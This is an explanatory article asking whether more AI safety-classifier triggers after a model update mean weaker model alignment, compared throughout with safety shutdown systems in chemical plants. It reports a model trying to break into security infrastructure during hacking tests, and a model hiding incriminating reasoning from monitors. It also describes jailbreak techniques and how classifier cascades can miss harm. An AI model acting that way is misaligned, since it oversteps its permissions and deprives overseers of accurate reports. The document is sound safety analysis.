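# Does a rise in AI classifier triggers after a model update mean the model's own alignment has weakened?

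## What are the inner and outer layers, and what is the question?

Companies that offer AI models to the public generally protect them against misuse in two ways. They train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and they surround it with classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check what goes into and out of the model and step in when they detect something the developer prohibits. Suppose a developer updates its model, and the next day the classifier steps in 9% more often than the day before. Has the model become less safe?

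A classifier around an AI model can fire more often because the model's alignment has weakened, because different people are using the model, or because someone has adjusted the classifier. Industrial safety offers a reason to suspect weaker alignment. When a chemical plant's emergency system has to act often, engineers suspect that the ordinary controls are failing, and the classifier looks like the same kind of equipment. In *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards around its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitors that watch for unauthorized actions and hopes that future models will be "aligned well enough that these safeguards are never triggered". If the ideal is no triggers at all, a 9% increase looks like a step in the wrong direction.

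### A trained model and a classifier around it

A large language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. At that stage it may continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a recipe for soup. Developers change this in post-training, when they show the model examples of the behaviour they want and reward or penalise its answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models this way to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, according to its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). If a model can also act on a computer, developers train it to stay within its task and permissions.

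The inner layer, also called model-level alignment, is the model's own tendency, produced by this training, to refuse harmful requests and stay within its instructions. The same numerical weights produce refusals and every other answer, so an update that a developer makes for an unrelated purpose, such as better programming, can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Users can also get round it with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make the model answer anyway. Some jailbreaks bury the request in a very long prompt, and others disguise it with odd capitalisation.

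The outer layer is a classifier or monitor separate from that training. Anthropic builds its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what the rules allow and forbid. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. With Claude's help, Anthropic's researchers turn the list into many artificial requests and answers, translate these into other languages, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and train the classifier on the result. Most classifiers read text, but a probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

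When a classifier fires, the product may block the exchange, so that the user gets no answer, or hand the request to a less capable model, which is known as fallback. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its classifiers caught in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice of the switch. Some products use both methods. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a narrow set of higher-risk requests either fall back or are blocked.

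Alternatively, the classifier may only flag the exchange for a closer look. In a monitoring setup that OpenAI described in August 2026, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators, with the aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar cascade, in which a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends doubtful exchanges to a stronger classifier. Because the probe does not block an answer by firing, the developer can set it to fire readily. A count of firings in such a system is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage it came from.

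Developers keep both layers because each lets some attacks through. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The set included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% reflects strong attacks rather than ordinary harmful requests. Anthropic also invited the public to attack the model with classifiers for a week. On the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using the same strategy for every question.

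A practical advantage of classifiers is that Anthropic can quickly adapt the constitution behind them when a new attack appears. OpenAI nevertheless warns that its monitors cannot replace good alignment as models grow more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the "primary lever" and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

### The counterpart in a chemical plant

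In an industrial plant, a controller keeps the pressure in a vessel near a set value by opening and closing valves. If the controller fails and the pressure climbs too far, a separate system with its own sensors shuts the process down. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) calls the controller the basic process control system (BPCS) and the shutdown equipment the safety instrumented system (SIS). Its text is identical to that of a 2003 international standard. The trained model corresponds to the BPCS and the classifier to the SIS.

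According to the standard, when a shutdown function acts only on demand, a dangerous failure of that function creates a potential hazard only if the process or the BPCS also fails. Similarly, a harmful answer from an AI system reaches the user only if the model gives it and the classifier misses it. The standard calls a shutdown without cause a "false trip" and classes it as a "safe failure" because it does not leave the plant unprotected. What engineers conclude from frequent trips depends heavily on which trips were responses to a real failure of control.

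### What developers count and what they want to know

The same distinction needs fixed terms when applied to AI. The examples in the table come from an invented day on which a classifier checks about a million of a model's answers. "Harmful" here means prohibited by the developer's rules.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | A request for prohibited content or action | A user asks how to make a nerve agent; users make 1,000 such requests that day |
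| Pass-through rate | The share of attempts to which the model gives a harmful response | The model gives a harmful answer to 100 of the 1,000: 10% |
| Demand | An occasion that calls for the outer layer, because the inner layer has let something harmful through | Each of those 100 answers |
| Trigger | One firing of the outer layer, whether or not the content was harmful | The classifier fires 590 times |
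| True trigger | A trigger on prohibited content | It fires on 90 of the harmful answers |
| False trigger | A trigger on content that is not prohibited | It fires on a chemistry student's homework, and on 499 other harmless answers |
| Sensitivity | The share of harmful outputs on which the classifier fires | 90 of 100: 90% |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless outputs on which the classifier fires | 500 of about a million: 0.05% |

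The developer's log for that day shows 590 triggers. It does not show the number that matters for judging the model, which is the 100 demands. The classifier missed 10 of them, and the other 90 are mixed in with 500 false triggers that look the same until somebody reviews them. About 85% of the triggers came from harmless answers, even though the classifier wrongly fired on only one harmless answer in 2,000. This happens whenever harmless traffic vastly outnumbers attempts.

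The invented false-positive rate is based on a real figure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the Anthropic paper the cascade comes from, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Anthropic's summary describes this as the rate on harmless queries. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent only if almost all the traffic is harmless. Neither includes cases where the first stage fires but the query isn't refused.

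A true trigger can also occur without a demand. If the classifier blocks a request before the model answers, it may block something the model would have refused anyway, in which case the inner layer has not failed.

Claude Fable 5 shows how wide the gap can be in a real product. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned them cautiously, and its *Classifier Fallback & Billing* warned customers that benign technical work would sometimes trigger them, so the figure does not measure how often the model was about to do something harmful. Anthropic was stricter in biology, where it at first blocked almost every query. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a later rewrite of the classifier, which changed its rules, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Many of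 the requests that no longer triggered it were everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

Even the distinction between true and false triggers depends on the developer's rules. Anthropic counts a trigger as a false positive when the content falls outside its rules, whatever the user intended. Its rules for Fable 5 still cover toxicology and molecular design, because the knowledge is useful both to drug developers and to people who want a weapon. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, came out of research on the toxic components of snake venom. A chemist with entirely good intentions could cause a true trigger by doing similar work today.

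### When a model has become weaker

The inner layer weakens when the pass-through rate rises on the same attempts. The attempts have to be the same because even an unchanged model will give more harmful answers if attackers find better jailbreaks. Finding out whether the model has changed therefore requires giving the same requests to the old and new versions.

OpenAI made such a comparison before it released GPT-6 Astra. On its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The pass-through rates were therefore at most 8.5% and 41%. The true rates may be lower, because a model that doesn't refuse may still give an answer too vague or too wrong to do harm. The improvement is still large, and it comes from the model, since both versions were given the same tests.

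A newer and more capable model can also come out of training with a weaker inner layer than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) accompanied two successors to that generation in November. The Substack writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement in the card that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI made its adjustment after those tests, so they do not show how the released versions compare.

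However, the new models did about as well as the old one on most of the OpenAI alignment evaluations in the card, particularly those for long tasks with tools. Resistance to jailbreaks and respect for instructions are both part of the inner layer, and one can weaken without the other. Anyone claiming that a model has weakened should therefore specify the kind of attempt involved.

Sometimes a model oversteps its instructions without anyone asking it to. A comparison between models then has to use the same tasks rather than the same requests. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by breaking into the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

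In another simulation, which used more than 54,000 internal tasks from the programming tool Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it is far better evidence than a comparison of two days' traffic because the set of tasks was fixed. However, the same safety overview reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitors no longer catch.

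### Three explanations for the 9%

The developer with 9% more triggers has no such comparison yet, only two daily totals. The updated model may be giving harmful responses to more of the same attempts, so the classifier has more to catch. More people may be making attempts or doing legitimate work close to a prohibited topic. Retraining or a lower threshold may also have made the classifier fire on content it used to let pass.

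More than one of these can be true of the same update, because developers tend to change several things at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a new set of classifiers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with tighter default restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity requests and opened it to subscribers on several ChatGPT plans the same day.

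## What do plant engineers conclude when a safety system trips often?

When a plant's safety system trips more often than its designers assumed, engineers conclude that something in the plant differs from the design and look for the cause. The ordinary controls may be at fault, but the cause may also be dirty fuel or skipped maintenance. If the system shut the process down when nothing was wrong, the fault is in the safety system itself.

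The rules behind this practice come from IEC 61511, an international standard for industries such as chemicals, oil and gas, and paper. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2003 text. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a second edition in 2016 and has since withdrawn the first, but the 2003 text already contained the basic approach to trips.

### An expected rate, written down in advance

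Before engineers build a safety system, they work out what could go wrong in the process and how often. The 2003 text requires them to record the assumptions behind this analysis, including the probable rate of demands. A demand is a condition that requires the safety system to act, such as pressure that the controller has failed to hold down.

Engineers then write a specification for each safety function, meaning one automatic response to one hazard. The specification must include the assumed sources and rate of demand, the trip point (the measured value at which the function acts), and the highest acceptable rate of spurious, or false, trips.

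Under the standard, engineers must assume that the ordinary controls (the BPCS) fail dangerously at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once every 11 years, unless the BPCS itself conforms to the standard. The British safety regulator HSE sets the same limit for systems that are not safety-related.

A control system can also protect against trouble that starts elsewhere, for instance by opening a vent when a pump fails. If engineers count an ordinary basic process control system (BPCS) as protection, they must credit it with a risk reduction factor below 10, which means assuming that it will fail to help in more than one in ten cases. According to a note in the standard, they should also consider that part of the BPCS may have started the trouble.

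IEC 61511 treats occasional failures of control as normal. A single trip caused by a controller fault after 11 years of service does not show that the controls have deteriorated.

Once the plant is running, the 2003 text requires its operators to have procedures for comparing the actual demand rate with the rate that designers assumed when they decided how reliable each function had to be. Operators also have to record demand rates. When they analyse differences between the expected and actual behaviour of the safety system, they have to monitor what causes demands and false trips.

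The 2016 edition made these duties more specific. Its list of things to monitor, quoted in *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019), includes the demand rate on each safety function and the frequency and cause of spurious trips. The first edition, from 2003, already used "shall", the standard's word for a requirement, both for checking demand rates and for monitoring causes. Grone, who works in the safety services business of the equipment maker Schneider Electric, is therefore not quite right that such practices were only recommendations in that edition.

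Guidance for the Norwegian oil and gas industry is similar. In *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) list demand rates among the design assumptions that a company has to carry over into operation. They warn that assumptions in one design document sometimes conflict with the specification or with the data in the maintenance system. When performance deviates from the target, they recommend analysing the causes before deciding how to proceed, because better procedures or more training may solve the problem without any change to the safety system.

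SINTEF, the research institute behind this guidance, has since revised it, most recently in its *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023). Lundteigen and Kvam (2025) present a method that draws on the revision and includes a step for following up the demand rate.

A note in IEC 61511 also recommends that engineers review any change to the basic process control system, other equipment or operating conditions to see whether it will affect the nature or frequency of demands on the safety system. If the effect is adverse, they should check whether the safety system still reduces the risk enough. The closest counterpart in AI is a model update. A developer who followed this note would estimate the update's effect on the classifier before release, instead of finding it in the logs afterwards.

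### How the demand rate affects the risk

Engineers need the demand rate because it determines how many dangerous events get past a safety function of a given reliability. For a function that rarely has to act, the relationship is a simple multiplication:

hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. Suppose an emergency shutdown system faces 0.1 demands a year, or one in 10 years, and has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. The plant can then expect 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 hazardous events a year, or one in 1,000 years. If the demand rate rises to one a year, the result is 0.01, or one in 100 years. Hazardous events become ten times as frequent, even though the shutdown system has not changed and would still pass all its tests.

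Hokstad (2014) describes this quantity as the rate of demands that occur while the safety system is in a failed state. The multiplication works only if the fault that caused the demand has not also disabled the safety function.

Designers use the formula in reverse to work out how reliable the function has to be, given the accident frequency they can tolerate and the demand rate they expect. IEC 61511 sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

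| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

If designers assume too low a demand rate, they choose too low a safety integrity level, and they cannot validate the assumption before the plant runs. According to *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety services vendor exida, hazardous events can then occur at nearly ten times the tolerable frequency even though the function meets its design target. Exida recommends a floor for the assumed rate, for example one demand in 10 years, so that engineers can check it against operating data. IEC 61511 already sets a similar floor for failures of an ordinary control system, about one in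 11 years.

### A heater that tripped five times in five years

Grone describes a small refinery where such an error went unnoticed for years. A safety function shut down the refinery's gas-fired heater if the fuel supply ran low. The design team expected this function to face a demand about once in 30 years, based on past experience and the planned maintenance of the gas regulator. At that rate, the function needed only SIL 1, so the refinery built it to that level.

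During a later safety audit, maintenance records showed that staff had replaced the filter in the fuel gas line five times. The maintenance supervisor explained that budget cuts had reduced the filter's scheduled service from once a quarter to once a year. The gas was of poor quality, so the filter now clogged more often and tripped the heater. Operators had recorded five of these trips in the previous five years.

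The refinery had kept testing its safety devices regularly, but those tests check whether a safety function will respond and can't measure how often the process will need it. The operators had also recorded the trips, but nobody had compared them with the rate of once in 30 years given in the design documents.

Five demands are enough for a firm conclusion here because, if demands arrived at random at the assumed rate, the chance of five or more in five years would be about one in a million. A single trip would have been unremarkable, with a probability of about 15%, and the probability of two or more would have been about 1%. Many safety functions never produce enough demands for a firm conclusion. exida's recorded webinar *Validating SIS Performance Assumptions* (2025) covers, among other subjects, how to get statistically useful results from such data.

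The safety auditor reran the design calculation with the actual demand rate. Grone reports that the heater needed SIL 3, two levels above what it had, but his figures don't quite support this. He gives the new rate as one demand a year but prints it as "1.0E-01", which is one in 10 years. Going from one demand in 30 years to one a year is a thirtyfold increase, so a function that originally needed a risk reduction of 10 to 100 would now need 300 to 3,000. That is SIL 2 or SIL 3, depending on where in the range it started. With the printed figure, the increase would be only threefold and could not lead to SIL 3.

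The case is still a good illustration, because thirty times as many demands mean about thirty times as many expected hazardous events, whatever the exact level. But a count of trips can mislead an engineer about their cause. These trips came from a dirty filter, which was part of neither the safety system nor the heater's controller, so an engineer who saw only the five trips and concluded that the controller was failing would have repaired the wrong thing.

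### From the count to the cause

IEC 61511 requires operators to find the cause of frequent trips, and it contains no rule that such trips mean the controls are failing. There is a mathematical reason why operators cannot skip this step. In slides for a Norwegian industry forum, Lundteigen (2024) explains that when several protective barriers act in sequence, the events that one barrier fails to stop become the demands on the next. The same calculation works for a controller and the safety system behind it.

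Suppose a process suffers 20 disturbances a year and the controller fails to correct one in 200 of them. The safety system then faces 0.1 demands a year. That rate doubles to 0.2 if the number of disturbances doubles to 40, or if it stays at 20 but the controller deteriorates and fails to correct one in 100. The trip log looks the same in both cases, although the controller is worse only in the second.

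Spurious trips also make the count harder to interpret. A faulty pressure sensor could shut down a heater five times in five years even though the gas pressure stayed normal. The refinery would then need a new sensor, and changing filters more often wouldn't help. The standard therefore lists the causes of demands and the causes of spurious trips as separate things to monitor, and the specification sets a separate limit for spurious trips.

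Once engineers have excluded the spurious trips, they can conclude that more demands on the same safety function mean more hazardous events, even before they know whether the demands come from a worn controller or dirty gas. At the refinery, the five trips were reason enough to doubt that SIL 1 was sufficient, but only the maintenance records could show that going back to quarterly filter changes might remove most of the demands.

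Engineers need to know the number of real demands and the reliability of the safety function to decide whether the protection is still adequate. To decide whether the controls have become worse, they also need to know how many disturbances the controls had to handle. They can't work out the number of real demands or disturbances from the total number of trips alone.

### What makes the inference work in a plant

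In practice, a rise in trips gives plant engineers good reason to suspect the controls or the equipment around them, because a few other explanations are unlikely in a plant or easy to rule out.

A safety system may trip more often because somebody has changed its settings. The specification records each trip point, and IEC 61511 requires authorisation and an analysis of the effect on safety before staff modify the system. If a heater shut down below a certain gas pressure five years ago, it should shut down below the same pressure today, so engineers can compare the two periods. AI developers revise their classifiers much more freely. For example, Anthropic's rewrite of the biology classifier for Fable 5 changed which questions the classifier should catch.

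Demands are also rare. If a design allows for one demand in 30 years, the normal number of trips in a year is close to zero, so a second or third trip stands out. The classifier around a popular AI model may fire thousands of times on an ordinary day, so a few dozen additional failures by the model could easily go unnoticed.

With so few trips, staff can investigate each one. They can hardly ignore it, because a shutdown stops production and IEC 61511 requires the safety system to hold the process in its safe state until somebody resets it, unless the specification provides otherwise. Investigators can examine pressure records and physical parts, such as a clogged filter. An AI developer with thousands of classifier triggers a day can review only a sample. Reviewers also have to judge whether a text breaks the developer's rules, which is harder than reading a pressure gauge.

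Finally, disturbances in a plant, such as dirty gas, have no intent behind them and do not adapt after a shutdown, so their number tends to stay steady unless somebody changes the equipment, the raw materials or the maintenance. People who want to misuse an AI model do adapt, and someone whose request the classifier blocks may rephrase it twenty times. A jailbreak that works may also spread to other users. Both can raise the number of triggers while the model stays the same.

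These conditions can weaken in a plant too. At the refinery, nobody investigated the trips properly until the audit, so the inference failed for five years even though the other conditions held. An AI developer can deliberately create some of the conditions, for example by leaving the classifier unchanged while updating the model.

### Low-demand and high-demand mode

According to *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025), IEC 61511 now places safety functions that act only on demand in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. A third category, continuous mode, covers functions that keep the process safe as part of normal operation. With five trips in five years, the refinery heater had moved from well inside low-demand mode to the edge of it.

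The distinction exists because a shutdown valve that seizes stays seized until a test or a demand reveals the problem. The probability of failure on demand is an average over the time between tests, and it reflects how long the function is likely to spend in this failed state. When demands are frequent, one of them will probably expose the fault soon after it appears. If staff then repair the valve, each breakdown leads to at most one hazardous event. So, according to a note in the 2003 text, when a function faces more than one demand a year, the hazard rate will not be higher than the rate at which the function fails dangerously.

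Engineers who ignore this can greatly overestimate how often hazardous events occur. In the whitepaper, Lundteigen and colleagues use hypothetical but realistic failure rates for a sensor, a logic unit and a valve, which add up to 4.1 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one in 28 years. With one test a year, the probability of failure on demand would be about 0.018. Multiplying that by 20 demands a year would give 0.36 hazardous events a year, or about one every three years. That is about ten times too high, because the equipment fails dangerously only about once in 28 years.

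For high-demand functions, engineers may use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, which does not depend on the demand rate. Lundteigen and colleagues note that the standard permits either measure for these functions and gives no guidance on how to choose.

Their example is a drum that collects gas when operators relieve the pressure in other parts of a plant. When the pressure in the drum reaches a set value, a safety function has to open a valve to send the gas to a flare, where it burns. The designers expect this to happen two to five times a year, so four openings in one year would be no sign of failing controls. Four low-gas trips of the refinery heater in one year would have been extraordinary, because those trips were expected much less often.

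More frequent demands do make a safety system harder to design. In the whitepaper's example, which includes a mechanical device as backup, hazardous events must happen less than once in 10,000 years. This requires a probability of failure on demand of 0.005 at two demands a year and 0.0005 at 20. Reaching 0.0005 with the example's equipment would take about 36 tests a year. The whitepaper describes this as unrealistic, partly because so much testing would wear out the devices.

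Lundteigen and colleagues suggest a testing strategy that gives some credit for successful responses to real demands. This makes sense for a valve, since operators are likely to notice if it fails to open. The same reasoning is risky for a classifier, because each true trigger shows only that it caught one harmful answer, and the harmful answers it missed do not appear in the trigger log.

A classifier that fires thousands of times a day far exceeds the threshold of one demand a year, even after subtracting false triggers. The 100 demands on the hypothetical day described earlier would amount to 36,500 a year. At that rate, the model would be failing catastrophically by the refinery heater's standards, but the result might be ordinary for a model that faces 1,000 attempts a day, some of them with strong jailbreaks.

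For a classifier, the multiplication is more useful than the distinction between the modes. A seized valve fails every time until somebody repairs it, but a classifier can miss one harmful answer and catch the next. So even at thousands of demands a day, the number of harmful answers that get past it is the number of demands times the share it misses.

The rule that a healthy safety system rarely has to act therefore doesn't always hold for such a classifier, but a developer can still compare its triggers with an expected rate. Before an update, the developer could write down how many triggers it expects from a given amount and mix of traffic at the current classifier settings, and how many of those it expects to be true. If the actual number were then 9% higher, the developer would have the same kind of discrepancy that plant engineers have to explain.

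A 9% rise over the previous day is weaker evidence, because the previous day's total was not a forecast of today's traffic, but it is unlikely to be pure chance. If a classifier fires 10,000 times a day and the triggers are independent, random variation will typically change the total by only about 1%. A developer with that many triggers can be fairly sure that something has changed, whereas plant engineers often have too few trips to tell. The change could be in the model, the users or the classifier.

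## Which AI safeguards have trigger counts that depend on the model?

Whether the updated model could have caused the extra 9% depends on what the classifier reads. If it reads only users' requests, it will fire equally often on the same requests whichever model answers them. If it reads the answers, its count can rise when the updated model answers harmful requests that the previous one refused.

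Developers often use several classifiers together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that run at the same time, each built to detect one type of harm. A trigger total across classifiers can mix counts that depend on the model with counts that don't.

### Input classifiers

An input classifier checks a request before the model answers it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example has an input classifier that detects 90% of the day's 1,000 attempts and records them without blocking them, so it fires 900 times. The developer then switches to a model that gives harmful answers to 20% of attempts instead of 10%. On the same requests, the input classifier still fires 900 times, but a classifier with 90% sensitivity that reads the answers would catch 180 harmful answers instead of 90.

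Real models can differ by much more than that. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe a test by their company, Scale AI, which used 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) gave prohibited answers to 44% of them, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 answers. An input classifier would have received the same prompts in every case. Part of the gap may come from the classifiers that companies often run around their closed models.

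Oathout and colleagues advise testers to score the user's request separately from the model's response. An input classifier can help score the request, but a person or an automated system must read the response to score it.

In longer conversations, the input depends partly on the model because it normally includes the model's earlier answers. If one of those answers revealed something harmful, a classifier that reads the whole conversation may fire on it when the user sends the next message. In agent work, where a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor, much of the input may be commands and files that the model wrote. An input classifier's trigger count can then depend on the model almost as much as an output classifier's does.

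A user's next message also depends on the model's last answer. If users rephrase requests that the model refuses, a stricter model can cause more input classifier triggers than a lenient one.

### What a blocked request hides

If an input classifier blocks a request, the model never receives it, so the developer can't tell from the log whether the model would have refused.

Firewalls that filter traffic to websites have a similar problem. Cloudflare's *Always-on detections* (2026) explains that once a firewall rule blocks a request, evaluation stops, so the security team can't see what the other rules would have found. If the team sets the firewall only to log requests, it can see what every rule finds, but the firewall no longer protects the site. Cloudflare now runs all its detection rules on every request and decides separately whether to block. This shows the results of the other rules,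 but not how the website would have responded to a blocked request.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many refusals come from an input classifier and how many from the model behind it. They placed a text classifier called WildGuard in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They disguised harmful requests from a public benchmark in one of two ways and used 100 requests for each combination of model and disguise.

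When WildGuard classified a request as unsafe, the system returned a fixed refusal message without sending the request to the model. Otherwise, the model received the request unchanged. The researchers recognized WildGuard's blocks by the exact wording of the fixed message and used another AI model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. They then calculated the classifier's share, which is its blocks divided by all refusals, in three settings that differ in what WildGuard could read.

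| What WildGuard received | Blocks by WildGuard, per 100 requests | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request arrived in a part of the input it does not read | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as an attacker would send it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

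The last setting can occur in testing but not in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also supply the plain version. The researchers examined released test software and a widely used benchmark, and found that the data format often makes it easy to give the classifier the wrong version by accident. A developer who made this mistake before release would greatly overestimate how much the classifier contributes.

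With the plain request, the model's refusals fell from between 34 and 44 to about 1 because WildGuard blocked 98 of the 100 requests before they reached the model. The model had not changed, but a developer who tracked only its refusals might conclude that its alignment had collapsed.

Many of WildGuard's blocks also made no difference to the outcome. Without WildGuard, between 39% and 60% of the disguised requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model and the disguise. With WildGuard reading the disguised text, between 25% and 48% did. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 requests but prevented only 9 to 20 harmful answers. Between a third and two thirds of its blocks were therefore correct but unnecessary, because the model would not have given a harmful answer anyway. This estimate is rough, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

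A count of zero can be equally uninformative. In a related test, two text-only classifiers blocked none of 100 undisguised harmful requests placed in a part of the input they do not read. The count was zero for both models tested, although Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 4% of the requests and Pixtral-12B to about 60%. Classifiers also produce no triggers when a developer leaves them switched off, as in a case reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

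The main result held when the researchers collected the data again, and two preregistered predictions held on 20 new combinations. The researchers warn against applying the exact figures to other systems. All the classifiers in this comparison read only the input. The shares show which layer refused, but they don't measure how much harm each layer prevented.

The method is easy for a developer to copy because the developer knows the wording of its own system's block message. An outsider has to guess from timing or style whether a refusal came from the classifier or the model.

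### Output and exchange classifiers

An output classifier checks what the model has written. It is the closest of these safeguards to a plant's safety system, because it has something harmful to catch only after the inner layer has failed. Each true trigger is a demand that the classifier met. If the attempts and the classifier's sensitivity stay the same, the number of true triggers rises with the pass-through rate.

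False triggers depend on the model's answers too. A new model that explains ordinary chemistry in more detail may set off the classifier more often, even if harmful answers are no more common.

Some output classifiers check an answer as the model writes it and stop it partway. The developer learns more from this than from an input block, because they can see that the model had started to answer. They still can't tell whether the full answer would have done any harm.

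A classifier that reads only the answer can also miss harm that depends on the request. If the request gives ordinary words a hidden meaning, the answer may look innocent by itself. Anthropic therefore developed an exchange classifier, which reads both together. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the classifier first checks the request alone. It then checks the answer in small batches as the model produces it, each time together with the request.

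Anthropic had people attack both designs. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries with the older pair of separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 with the exchange classifier. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The exchange classifier's rate was about half as high, but with so few vulnerabilities the difference could be due to chance. At the older system's rate, attackers would find about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries on average, and two or fewer about one time in five.

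An exchange classifier's total count combines triggers from different points in the exchange, so a developer needs to know when each one occurred to interpret it. If the classifier fires before the model has written anything, it is working as an input classifier, and in a single exchange the model had no influence on the result. If it fires halfway through a detailed answer, the model has probably written something harmful. A trigger on the first few words is harder to interpret because the classifier has little besides the request to evaluate.

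### A probe and a second classifier

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is the cascade mentioned earlier, with an exchange classifier as its second stage. Anthropic added the probe to save computing power, because the exchange classifier alone used about 50% more than the older pair.

The system works in these steps:

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an answer, the probe reads the model's activations at each token. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score.
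2. A moving average smooths the score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't set off the probe.
3. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.
4. The system combines the two scores and uses the result to decide whether to refuse:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

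Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5's real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In a shadow deployment, a new system normally scores real traffic without acting on the results. The complete system refused the 0.05% of traffic already mentioned, but the probe escalated about 5.5%.

A log could record either figure as the number of triggers. For every million exchanges, the probe would fire about 55,000 times and the system would refuse about 500. The paper calls the 0.05% refusal rate a "flag rate", but it also describes exchanges as flagged when the first stage escalates them. A 9% increase in escalations would add almost 5,000 per million exchanges, and it could happen without any more refusals.

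Escalations also include a lot of harmless material. When Anthropic compared a probe with separately trained classifiers, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often. A first stage may screen for topic rather than harm. According to the paper, OpenAI's comparable biology safeguard starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is related to biology, so its count could rise when students are studying for a biology exam.

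A new model can change both the escalation and refusal counts in Anthropic's system. The exchange classifier reads the model's words, and the probe reads its activations. Two models could write the same answer with different activations, and the same probe would then score it differently, so each new model needs its own probe. The probe affects refusals as well as escalations because its score makes up more than half of the final score.

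A probe can trigger even when the model was not about to comply. Anthropic explains that activations can indicate a harmful request before the model has formulated a response. If the model then refuses, the probe has detected an attempt that it wasn't needed to stop.

### When the model assesses its own conversations

In October 2026, Anthropic described a safeguard in which the model that had the conversation also classifies it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. Claude also records whether it refused and gives a one-sentence explanation. The assessment needs little extra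 computing because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory.

Users do not see these assessments, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Since June, the system has run on Claude Fable 5 and every model released after it. It only flags conversations for later review, and Anthropic leaves blocking to its existing real-time safeguards.

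On Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so harmful conversations that both missed do not lower it.

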